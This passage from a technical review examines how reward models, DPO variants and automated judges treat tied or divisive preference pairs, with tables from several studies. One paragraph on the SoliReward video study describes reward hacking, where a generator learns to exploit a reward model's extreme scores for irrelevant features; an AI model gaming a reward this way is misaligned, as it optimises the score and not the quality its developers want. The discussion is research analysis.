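Small margins shrink by a larger proportion. A true margin of 0.2 falls by 25% to 0.15, while a margin of 3 falls by 15% to 2.54. If every margin shrank by the same proportion, the developer could compensate later by giving the reward more weight in training, but uneven shrinkage is harder to undo.

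The same arithmetic works for the other treatments and for annotators who follow the Davidson model. The table shows the margin a developer would learn when the true margin is 1, with the same parameters as before.

| Treatment | Annotators follow Rao-Kupper | Annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Force a winner by coin toss | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Half-and-half label | 0.77 | 0.50 |
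| Model the tie with the matching formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties does not distort the estimated margin between two responses if annotators behave as Davidson's model assumes, but it exaggerates the margin by almost half if they behave as Rao and Kupper's model assumes. Labelling each tie as half a win for each response makes every margin too small under both models. Modelling ties explicitly recovers the true margin only when the developer has the right formula and parameter, and in the papers that use these models, the parameter is mostly assumed or chosen by trial.

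#### When annotators don't toss a coin

The shrinkage result assumes that annotators who are forced to choose on a tied pair toss a coin. Under the threshold model, they may instead perceive a difference too small to report and choose according to it. A's share is then exactly $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the Bradley-Terry model recovers the full margin of 1. Wu's experiment with reversed labels suggested that votes on close pairs carry some real information, so the shrinkage in actual datasets is probably milder than the formula predicts.

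Undecided annotators distort the margin more when they all follow the same rule than when they choose at random. If they all pick the shorter response, as NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 required for tied pairs, A's true margin of 1 rises to 2.10 when A is shorter but falls to −0.10 when B is shorter, so that B ranks higher despite being the worse response.

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for forced-choice data. To undo the shrinkage, the loss should compare the votes with a shrunken version of the model's margin, so that a margin of 1 counts as 0.77. But as the paper describes it, the method subtracts the shrinkage term. That term is negative when A is better, so subtracting it widens the margin. Training this way would shrink the learned margin a second time, to about 0.58.

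The correction nevertheless appeared to help. On HH-RLHF, it raised the accuracy of a very small model trained with DPO from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one automated judge and 54% according to another. Without a clearer account of the method, these gains are hard to attribute to the removal of shrinkage.

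### What ties do to DPO

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson tie models, keeping their parameters at 3 and 1 respectively. On a pair with a winner, both versions widen the reward margin, as ordinary DPO does. On a tied pair, both reduce the margin towards zero, and the Rao-Kupper version does so more strongly. At a margin of 3, the slope of its loss is 0.85, compared with 0.32 for the Davidson version and 0.45 for a half-and-half label.

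The researchers had no human tie labels, so they built tied pairs in two ways.

- **Translation.** A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst made a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the nominal winner. Half of the training pairs were therefore ties.
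- **Summarization.** Human annotators had already chosen between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a model on these choices with DPO and used it to compute a reward margin for every pair. For each post, the pair with the smallest margin became the tie, which gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

They then trained models with and without the ties, and measured the quality of the output, judged automatically, and the *KL divergence* from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities from where they started.

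Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse at nearly every level of KL divergence, which supports developers who drop close pairs. The tie-aware versions, trained with the ties, reached about the same best quality as ordinary DPO did without them, while staying closer to the reference model. A developer might value that, since a model that moves far from its starting point can lose other abilities.

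#### Why ties hold the model in place

If annotators prefer A with probability $p$, the model that DPO would ideally reach satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a model writes a response and $\beta$ is the multiplier in DPO's score. For a true tie, $p$ is one half and the last factor is 1, so the ratio stays where it was. If the reference model writes A four times as often as B, it should go on doing so. A tie in DPO therefore doesn't make the two responses equally likely. It preserves whatever preference the reference model had.

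Ordinary DPO doesn't learn this from clear pairs alone. Chen and colleagues built 3,980 new clear pairs and as many ties from a separate set of translations and measured the reward margins. The table gives the average margin ± standard deviation for models trained with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
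| Ordinary DPO, with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The average margin on ties is small in every row, but the spread varies widely. A model trained only on clear pairs typically gives a tie a margin more than 10 points from zero, in either direction, and so is nearly certain of a preference where the metric shows none. Training on ties brings most of these margins much closer to zero. The tie-aware versions do this best, and the Davidson version also keeps the clear pairs further apart than ordinary DPO trained on the same ties.

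#### How far the ties resemble human ties

Two translations with equal BLEURT scores may not be equally good to a reader. For example, one might drop a name while the other is clumsy throughout. There are 496 possible pairs among 32 translations, so at least one pair will nearly always have almost identical scores, whatever the translations' faults. The summarization method takes one tie from every post, even if people would see a clear winner in all the pairs for that post. These ties are also pairs on which an earlier DPO model was unsure, and annotators may not be unsure about the same pairs.

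Liu and colleagues had two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, label ties in HH-RLHF by asking whether the two responses were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Both rates are far below the share of pairs with margins near zero in Wang and colleagues' analysis of the same dataset. The fourfold gap between Llama and Qwen suggests that whether a pair is labelled a tie depends a lot on which model does the labelling.

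Because ties were so rare, the researchers trained on smaller sets with different proportions of them. The tie-aware version of DPO did better relative to ordinary DPO as the proportion of ties rose, and its advantage was clearest when every pair was a tie. With only ties to train on, the tie-aware loss just keeps the model near its starting point, so this result suggests that ordinary DPO made the model worse by training it on differences that didn't exist. It doesn't show that the ties taught the model to write better responses.

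### Ties from human annotators

The best evidence with human tie labels comes from video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos. The annotators marked a win for A, a win for B or a tie on each of three criteria: visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt.

The researchers trained one reward model with Bradley-Terry and another with the Rao-Kupper formula, setting the tie parameter to 5. On held-out videos, the Bradley-Terry model often gave sizeable margins to pairs that annotators had called ties. The Rao-Kupper model kept most of those margins near zero and still separated clear winners from losers. So a reward model can learn from human ties to recognize near-ties in new pairs, at least for video. But the comparison only concerns margins, and a reward model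 whose margins better match human ties won't necessarily train a better video generator. The researchers also warn that their reward model can give high scores to videos that people find much worse.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) did test the effect on a generator, using a half-and-half label for ties. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on a criterion, such as whether bodies looked deformed, instead of comparing videos. The researchers then paired passing videos with failing ones as wins, and passing videos with each other as ties. When five annotators labelled a sample both ways, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for pass-or-fail judgments and 0.35 for direct comparisons.

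| Reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity of trained generator | Motion quality of trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training with a reward model | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Wins only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Wins and half-and-half ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The two reward models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on ties produced a better generator. Lian and colleagues explain this by *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score highly without getting better. When a reward model learns only from wins, nothing limits the gaps between its scores for good videos, so it may give a few of them extreme scores for some irrelevant feature. The generator then learns to produce that feature. Training on ties between passing videos reduces these extremes. The explanation is plausible and fits the distribution of scores, but both measures of the generator are automated,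 and the motion score comes from the reward model in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*.

The researchers refused to treat two failing videos as a tie, since one may have a slightly bent finger and the other a missing head. But the same objection applies to two passing videos, because one may be superb and the other only just acceptable. Treating them as equal means deciding that differences in quality above the passing standard don't matter, which can be a good decision. For example, a developer of a chat assistant might decide that once two answers are both correct and clear, the model should get no extra reward for the longer one.

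Tie-aware losses still fall as the margin grows on a pair with a clear winner. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) adopted the video researchers' tie-aware loss in *Reward Lightning* and found that this caused a problem when pairs set a real video against a generated one. Their reward model could widen the margin by picking up superficial signs of artificiality, which made it less sensitive to differences between two generated videos. They capped the margin on these easy pairs at the running average for close pairs. The objective in the paper's main text has terms only for wins, so the paper's results provide little evidence of how much the ties contributed.

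There is little comparable evidence from human ties on text responses. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset had annotated ties. MultiPref now has them and would be a good dataset for comparing the four treatments. A developer could train a model with each treatment on the same labels and have people judge the results.

### When the tie is really an attribute conflict

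In the Rao-Kupper model, people call a tie because the difference in quality is too small to report. That describes the boiling water pair well. But every tie-aware loss also pulls the reward margin to zero when someone presses the tie button because they are torn between the two wedding diets.

The error affects other pairs too. In the small-improvement test, annotators who are torn between the diets may still be torn after someone adds recipes to the gentler plan, even though they agree that the recipes improve it. Their labels are then two ties and a win, and no set of scores satisfies all three. If the three labels are equally common, minimizing the Rao-Kupper loss with parameter 3 puts the plan with recipes 1.8 points above the plan without, and the severe diet halfway between them. The ties weaken the unanimous preference for the plan with recipes, since without them the margin between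 the two versions would have kept growing.

Switching from Rao-Kupper to Davidson wouldn't help. Fang and colleagues place both in a broad family of models in which a single score for each item determines every result. If a tie counts as half a win, then in any of these models, when A is even with B and B is even with C, A must also be even with C.

A higher tie threshold would better fit torn annotators. With a tie parameter of 10, two responses with equal scores tie 82% of the time, and raising one response's score by a full point lowers that only to 75%. With a parameter of 3, the same improvement lowers the tie rate from 50% to 41.5%. A large threshold can therefore approximate an annotator whose choice barely responds to small improvements. But the model would have to learn a separate threshold for each kind of pair, which requires several votes per pair and a tie option that annotators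 use consistently.

A divided group causes a different mismatch. If five annotators firmly choose the severe diet, five firmly choose the gentler plan and nobody calls a tie, both tie models still fit a margin of zero. With the parameters in the earlier table, they predict about five ties in ten votes, and the chance of seeing none is about one in a thousand. A developer who compares predicted and actual ties could therefore spot some contested pairs, which is impossible with Bradley-Terry alone. But in DPO, a zero margin would still preserve the reference model's ratio between the two responses. If the reference model writes severe diets four times as often as gentle ones, the trained model would do the same.

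#### Ties on one attribute at a time

Annotators can avoid much of the problem by giving a separate verdict on each attribute, as the video annotators did for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. A tie on safety alone can't result from one response being safer and the other more helpful.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, go a step further and separate whether a feature matters from which side it favors. A language model compares two items and explains how they differ. For each feature $k$, the statistical model first predicts whether the explanation mentions it, and then which item it favors:

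$$P(\text{mentioned}) = \sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta_k) + \gamma_k\big), \qquad P(\text{favors A} \mid \text{mentioned}) = \sigma(\Delta_k)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the items on that feature, and $\log(2\cosh\Delta_k)$ is a smooth approximation of the gap's absolute value. The parameter $\gamma_k$ measures how readily the judge mentions the feature. The full model also includes a term for favouring the first item shown.

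Suppose $\gamma_k$ is −1 for both helpfulness and safety. If the severe diet leads by 2 on helpfulness and the gentler plan leads by 3 on safety, a judge mentions both features 65% of the time and neither 3% of the time. For two sentences about boiling water with no gap on either feature, the judge mentions both 18% of the time and neither 33% of the time. When two annotators both answer "tie", their explanations might therefore show that one saw no difference between the responses, while the other saw large differences that favored opposite responses.

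Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted features, such as years of experience, and it recovered all the features. However, they used explanations from language models, not ties from people. Human explanations could be less dependable, since most participants in Wu's experiment readily justified a choice they hadn't made.

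## Can reward models and automated judges tell a tie from a split opinion?

Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which can't show whether other annotators would disagree. Instead of paying for more votes, a developer could train a model to predict whether people would be indifferent between the two responses in a new pair or divided over them. Zhang and colleagues built such models and tested how ordinary reward models and automated judges treat both kinds of pair.

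### One number for two facts

A reward margin is a single number, so it can't separately represent which response people favor and how much they disagree. As the first section showed, the margin is zero for both the boiling water pair and the wedding diet pair.

Predicting the vote share directly doesn't solve the problem. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on calibrating automated judges, defines the correct answer for a pair $x$ as an average over annotators:

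$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_h[p_h(x)]$$

Here $p_h(x)$ is the chance that annotator $h$ picks response B. Its average across annotators is 50% if everyone chooses at random, and also if half always pick A and half always pick B, so a perfectly calibrated judge would report 50% in both cases.

### How ordinary reward models score divided pairs

In practice, ordinary reward models don't give a near-zero margin to pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. The table shows the average win probability these models gave to the response they scored higher on held-out pairs.

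| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators call a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Preferences diverge | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Each response has a strong supporter | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

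The models separate ties from splits to some extent, since ties get the smallest margins in every column, but they don't distinguish splits from consensus. With four annotators, the most lopsided vote possible on a diverging MultiPref pair is 3 to 1, or 75%, so an average confidence of 79.8% is higher than any of those votes could justify.

Training on every label made the models less confident about both agreed and divided pairs. On MultiPref, the model's confidence averaged 64.7% across all test pairs, and it matched the annotators' labels 64.8% of the time. Its confidence was therefore about right on average, but it was as high for divided pairs as for agreed ones.

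One possible reason is that a reward model scoring a new pair receives only the text, without the votes. Responses that divide people often differ in obvious ways, such as length or willingness to help, and the model has learned which side of that difference usually wins. Two sentences about boiling water offer far fewer such cues. The study didn't test this explanation.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

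The models that Zhang and colleagues tested come from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), in which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a remedy: a reward model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of one score. They were concerned with *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but isn't available to the reward model. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 paper showed that ordinary training on such data amounts to a Borda count, an election rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. The count ignores how much better or worse an option is for each person, as in the earlier coffee example.

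In the mean-and-variance version, the reward for response A follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The mean represents the average opinion of the response, and the standard deviation represents how much opinions vary. If the rewards for A and B are independent, the chance that someone prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

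where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the means are equal, this is 50% whatever the standard deviations are, so an even split under forced choice reveals nothing about the spread of opinion. Doubling every mean and standard deviation also leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by adding coarse quality labels as constraints.

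Zhang and colleagues instead use labels for ties and preference strength. In their model, an annotator reports a tie if the difference $r_A - r_B$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, a slight preference if its absolute value is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference if it is larger. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted share of each answer matches the annotators' answers as closely as possible.

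The invented votes from the first section illustrate the benefit. In the table, both pairs are assigned a mean difference of zero, and each is assigned a standard deviation chosen for the example.

| Pair | Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, model | 0.6 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Boiling water, annotators | – | 60% | 40% | 0% |
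| Wedding diet, model | 5.9 | 7% | 13% | 80% |
| Wedding diet, annotators | – | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The model fits both pairs well, and the standard deviation now carries the information that the reward margin leaves out.

#### When people disagree about both responses in the same way

Suppose that the wedding prompt gets two severe diets with almost the same wording. Annotators would disagree about how good each plan is, but anyone who disliked one would dislike the other, so the pair would be a near-tie. To represent this, the model needs the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards. The variance of the difference is then

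$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

If two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 4, their difference has a standard deviation of 5.7, much like the wedding diet pair. If the correlation is 0.99 instead, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.57, much like the boiling water pair.

During training, Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant that they tuned. A new pair has no tie labels, so they leave the correlation out when they test the model. They look for divided pairs by computing

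$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where $\lambda$ is another tuned constant and a low result suggests disagreement. The two severe diets would get a low result, so the method would probably flag them as a split even though hardly anyone would care which one won.

### How well the models find divided pairs

The researchers measured detection with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of divided pairs that a model correctly flags against the share of agreed pairs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

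For models with a single score per response, the researchers treated a small reward margin as the sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, wins only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with tie and strength labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | 0.648 |

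The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance, as expected if the agreed pairs included ties, since ties get the smallest margins. An existing 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Treating a large margin, rather than a small one, as the sign of disagreement would raise its score to 0.600, almost matching that of the model built for the task. The better detectors may therefore partly be picking up the absence of a tie.

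The wins-only row follows the 2023 method, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. That model also picked the annotators' preferred response only 53.3% of the time on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2. Adding the richer labels raised these figures to 66.4% and 68.4%, about the same as Bradley-Terry, so modeling disagreement did not reduce accuracy. The gain in detection on HelpSteer2 was only 0.009, though, which is smaller than the standard error of each AUROC, roughly 0.03 to 0.04 with test sets of about 500 pairs.

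Even 0.648 is a modest score. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 pairs are divided and a developer flags the 200 that look most divisive. If the model's outputs for divided and agreed pairs follow normal distributions with equal spread, about 78 of the flagged pairs will be divided, compared with 48 if pairs were flagged at random. The flags would help a project decide where to buy extra votes, but about 122 of them would be wrong.

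#### Why the rating classifier did best

The rating classifier predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. Its measure of disagreement is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s. If it predicts that 30% of annotators would give a 1 and 30% a 5, the product is 0.09. If it predicts that everyone would give a 3, the product is zero. But a classifier that cannot predict the ratings might assign 20% to each score, which gives a product of 0.04. A nonzero product can therefore reflect the classifier's uncertainty rather than disagreement among annotators.

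Predicting the whole distribution also seems to work better on other tasks. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models trained this way often ranked items by disagreement more accurately than models trained to predict the variance directly. The exception was a dataset of offensive language, where predicting the variance did slightly better on another measure. Predictions clustered in the middle of the range and understated the sharpest disagreements, which a developer would most want to find.

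#### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so when people split into two opposing camps, the most likely opinion under the model is one between them that nobody holds. Wang, He and colleagues avoid this with *diffusion*, a technique best known from image generators. Their model starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a reward. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of rewards that can have any number of peaks. In a comparison with repeated human annotations, the predicted distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more.

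However, a flexible output can't make up for information missing from the labels. One version of the model learns from 273,000 pairs that are labelled only with which response was chosen and which was rejected. The researchers give the chosen response an artificial target reward of +0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. If annotators choose at random when two responses are nearly tied, similar responses will get +0.5 and −0.5 about half the time each. The model could then predict a reward distribution with two peaks for a response that nobody feels strongly about. Another version learns from ratings on 19 attributes, which can give equally good responses the same scores.

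### Which pairs automated judges call a tie

Zhang and colleagues also tested an automated judge, a language model that compares two responses and can declare a tie. They used the judging prompt from the automated test Arena-Hard and counted how often the judge named a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
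| Preferences diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Each response has a strong supporter | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge's results on MultiPref resemble those of the reward models. The judge was much more likely to call a tie when people did, but it named a winner on diverging pairs as often as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the difference between ties and diverging pairs was small enough to be due to chance.

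The researchers argue that an ideal judge would call a tie when people are likely to disagree about which response is better. That would stop a benchmark from rewarding one side of a dispute, but it would also give the wedding diet pair the same verdict as the boiling water pair. A better format would give the judge separate answers for "people would disagree about this" and "these are equally good".

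#### Which side the judge takes

On diverging pairs in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that simply said they couldn't comply won 22%. That preference isn't necessarily a bias, because a refusal that offers help is often the better answer. Refusals that criticized the user or their values won 65% of the time, which is harder to defend.

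These rates don't show how the annotators voted on the same pairs. If most of them also favored compliance, the judge was only reproducing the majority preference. But either way, a model would lose points if its developer's policy is to refuse whenever some users would consider compliance unsafe.

The judge also scored clarifying questions below answers that covered several readings of a prompt, as described earlier. The researchers averaged scores across responses from several models, so part of that gap could come from which models produced each kind of response.

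They then looked for the same problems in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. The rating classifier scored responses from five leading models, and the researchers read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's own judge favored the complying response every time. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, a model had asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the problem occurs in a benchmark that is in use.

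#### Evidence from newer judges

Later studies give some idea of how newer judges handle disagreement, though they don't repeat the comparison of winner rates. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested three open-weight models as judges on MultiPref, whose annotators include experts and crowd workers. The judges used the same five-point scale as the annotators and saw each pair in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts' majority. So when the groups disagree, a judge's verdict can reflect one group's view even though its overall agreement rate looks respectable. The results also depended on the required answer format.

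Adding more automated judges isn't a reliable way to detect a human tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in AI responses, with a tie as one of three possible answers. A majority vote of eight language models matched only about half of the human labels, and a single small model trained on human preferences did slightly better. According to the paper, extra judges don't necessarily provide independent measurements, so the models can agree on a pair that people would disagree about.

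Models seem to respond more to human disagreement when they have a clear way to express doubt. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), language models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". They chose it more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. This suggests that an automated judge may be able to tell, to some degree, which questions are hard. But the annotators chose from the same three options, so whenever all three gave different answers, one of them had chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say". The result therefore doesn't show that models can recognize a disagreement between people who are each sure of their answer.

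### Testing reward models on equally good answers

Ties are easier to test when the correct verdict isn't a matter of opinion. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the RewardBench test, includes a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, that have several equally correct answers. The task in one prompt is to name a color of the rainbow. "Red" and "green" are both correct, so a reward model shouldn't strongly favor either, but it should score both above any wrong answer.

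The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 4 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.5. It meets the first requirement but not the second, because red leads green by 1 while green leads brown by only 0.5. During training, that model would give a language model more reward for switching from green to red than for correcting brown to green, so the language model might learn to say "red" every time.

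The scores below come from the paper's table of leading models, which dates from 2025, and more recent models may do better.

| Model | Ties | Average over all six parts of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Skywork's model had the highest average score but scored well below LMUnit on ties, so a reward model can be good at finding the best answer without treating equally good answers alike.

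Reward models that predict distributions had no clear advantage. QRM, which predicts several points along the distribution of rewards, scored 83.2, while an ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored 82.6. URM, which predicts a mean and a variance, scored 76.5, compared with 74.1 for an ordinary counterpart. With only 102 prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the models' training also differed in other ways.

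The Ties prompts are more like the boiling water pair than the wedding diet pair, because no informed person would object to "green". Malik and colleagues deliberately kept the benchmark's safety prompts away from areas where users might disagree about what a model should do. That makes the scores easier to trust, but a reward model could score perfectly and still choose arbitrarily between the responses in a contested pair.

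### Ties that come from the scoring scale

A judge can also produce a tie because it uses too few different scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 100-point scale and gave equal scores to about two thirds of pairs, while the reference scores tied on 16.1%.

These ties matter in *best-of-N selection*, where a system generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In the paper's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system must pick at random, which gives an average quality of about 0.74 instead of 0.90. With four real candidates per prompt, selecting by GPT-5's scores found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

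Direct comparison picked the better response in 78.5% of the tied pairs where the reference scores differed. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with a small gap between reference scores to 94.1% on pairs with a large one. The reference scores were stored for each response rather than taken from human votes on each pair, so these results don't show how many of the pairs people would have called ties.

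Over all 7,000 pairs in that experiment, scoring the responses separately achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice, and comparing them directly achieved 61.2%. Both figures were inflated by 500 pairs that included one deliberately unhelpful response. The advantage of direct comparison was less reliable when the judge had to choose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

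A rating scale can hide ties as well as create them. In the slide experiment by Fan and colleagues, human ties were frequent, but the judge rarely gave two slides exactly equal scores. Score gaps of less than 2 points did not predict people's choices, so the researchers recommend treating them as ties. Counting only equal scores as ties would produce far too many with GPT-5's ratings and far too few with the slide judge's.

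Coarse scores can be an advantage on the Ties prompts. A judge that gives every correct color a 10 and every wrong one a 1 meets both requirements perfectly. But coarse scoring hurts best-of-N selection when two correct answers both get a 10 and one is better explained.

Comparing responses directly takes more judgments than scoring them separately. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Sixteen responses need 16 scores but 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Their method trains a judge to score responses one at a time. During training, it samples several scores for each response in a pair and compares the two sets of scores. Averaging several sampled scores could break some artificial ties, since a response that gets 8, 8, 9 and 8 would come out ahead of one that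 gets 8 every time.

The variation among a judge's repeated scores measures how consistent the judge is, but people may disagree about a response that it scores the same way every time. A judge might choose the gentler diet plan in all ten runs, even though the ten annotators in the example split evenly.
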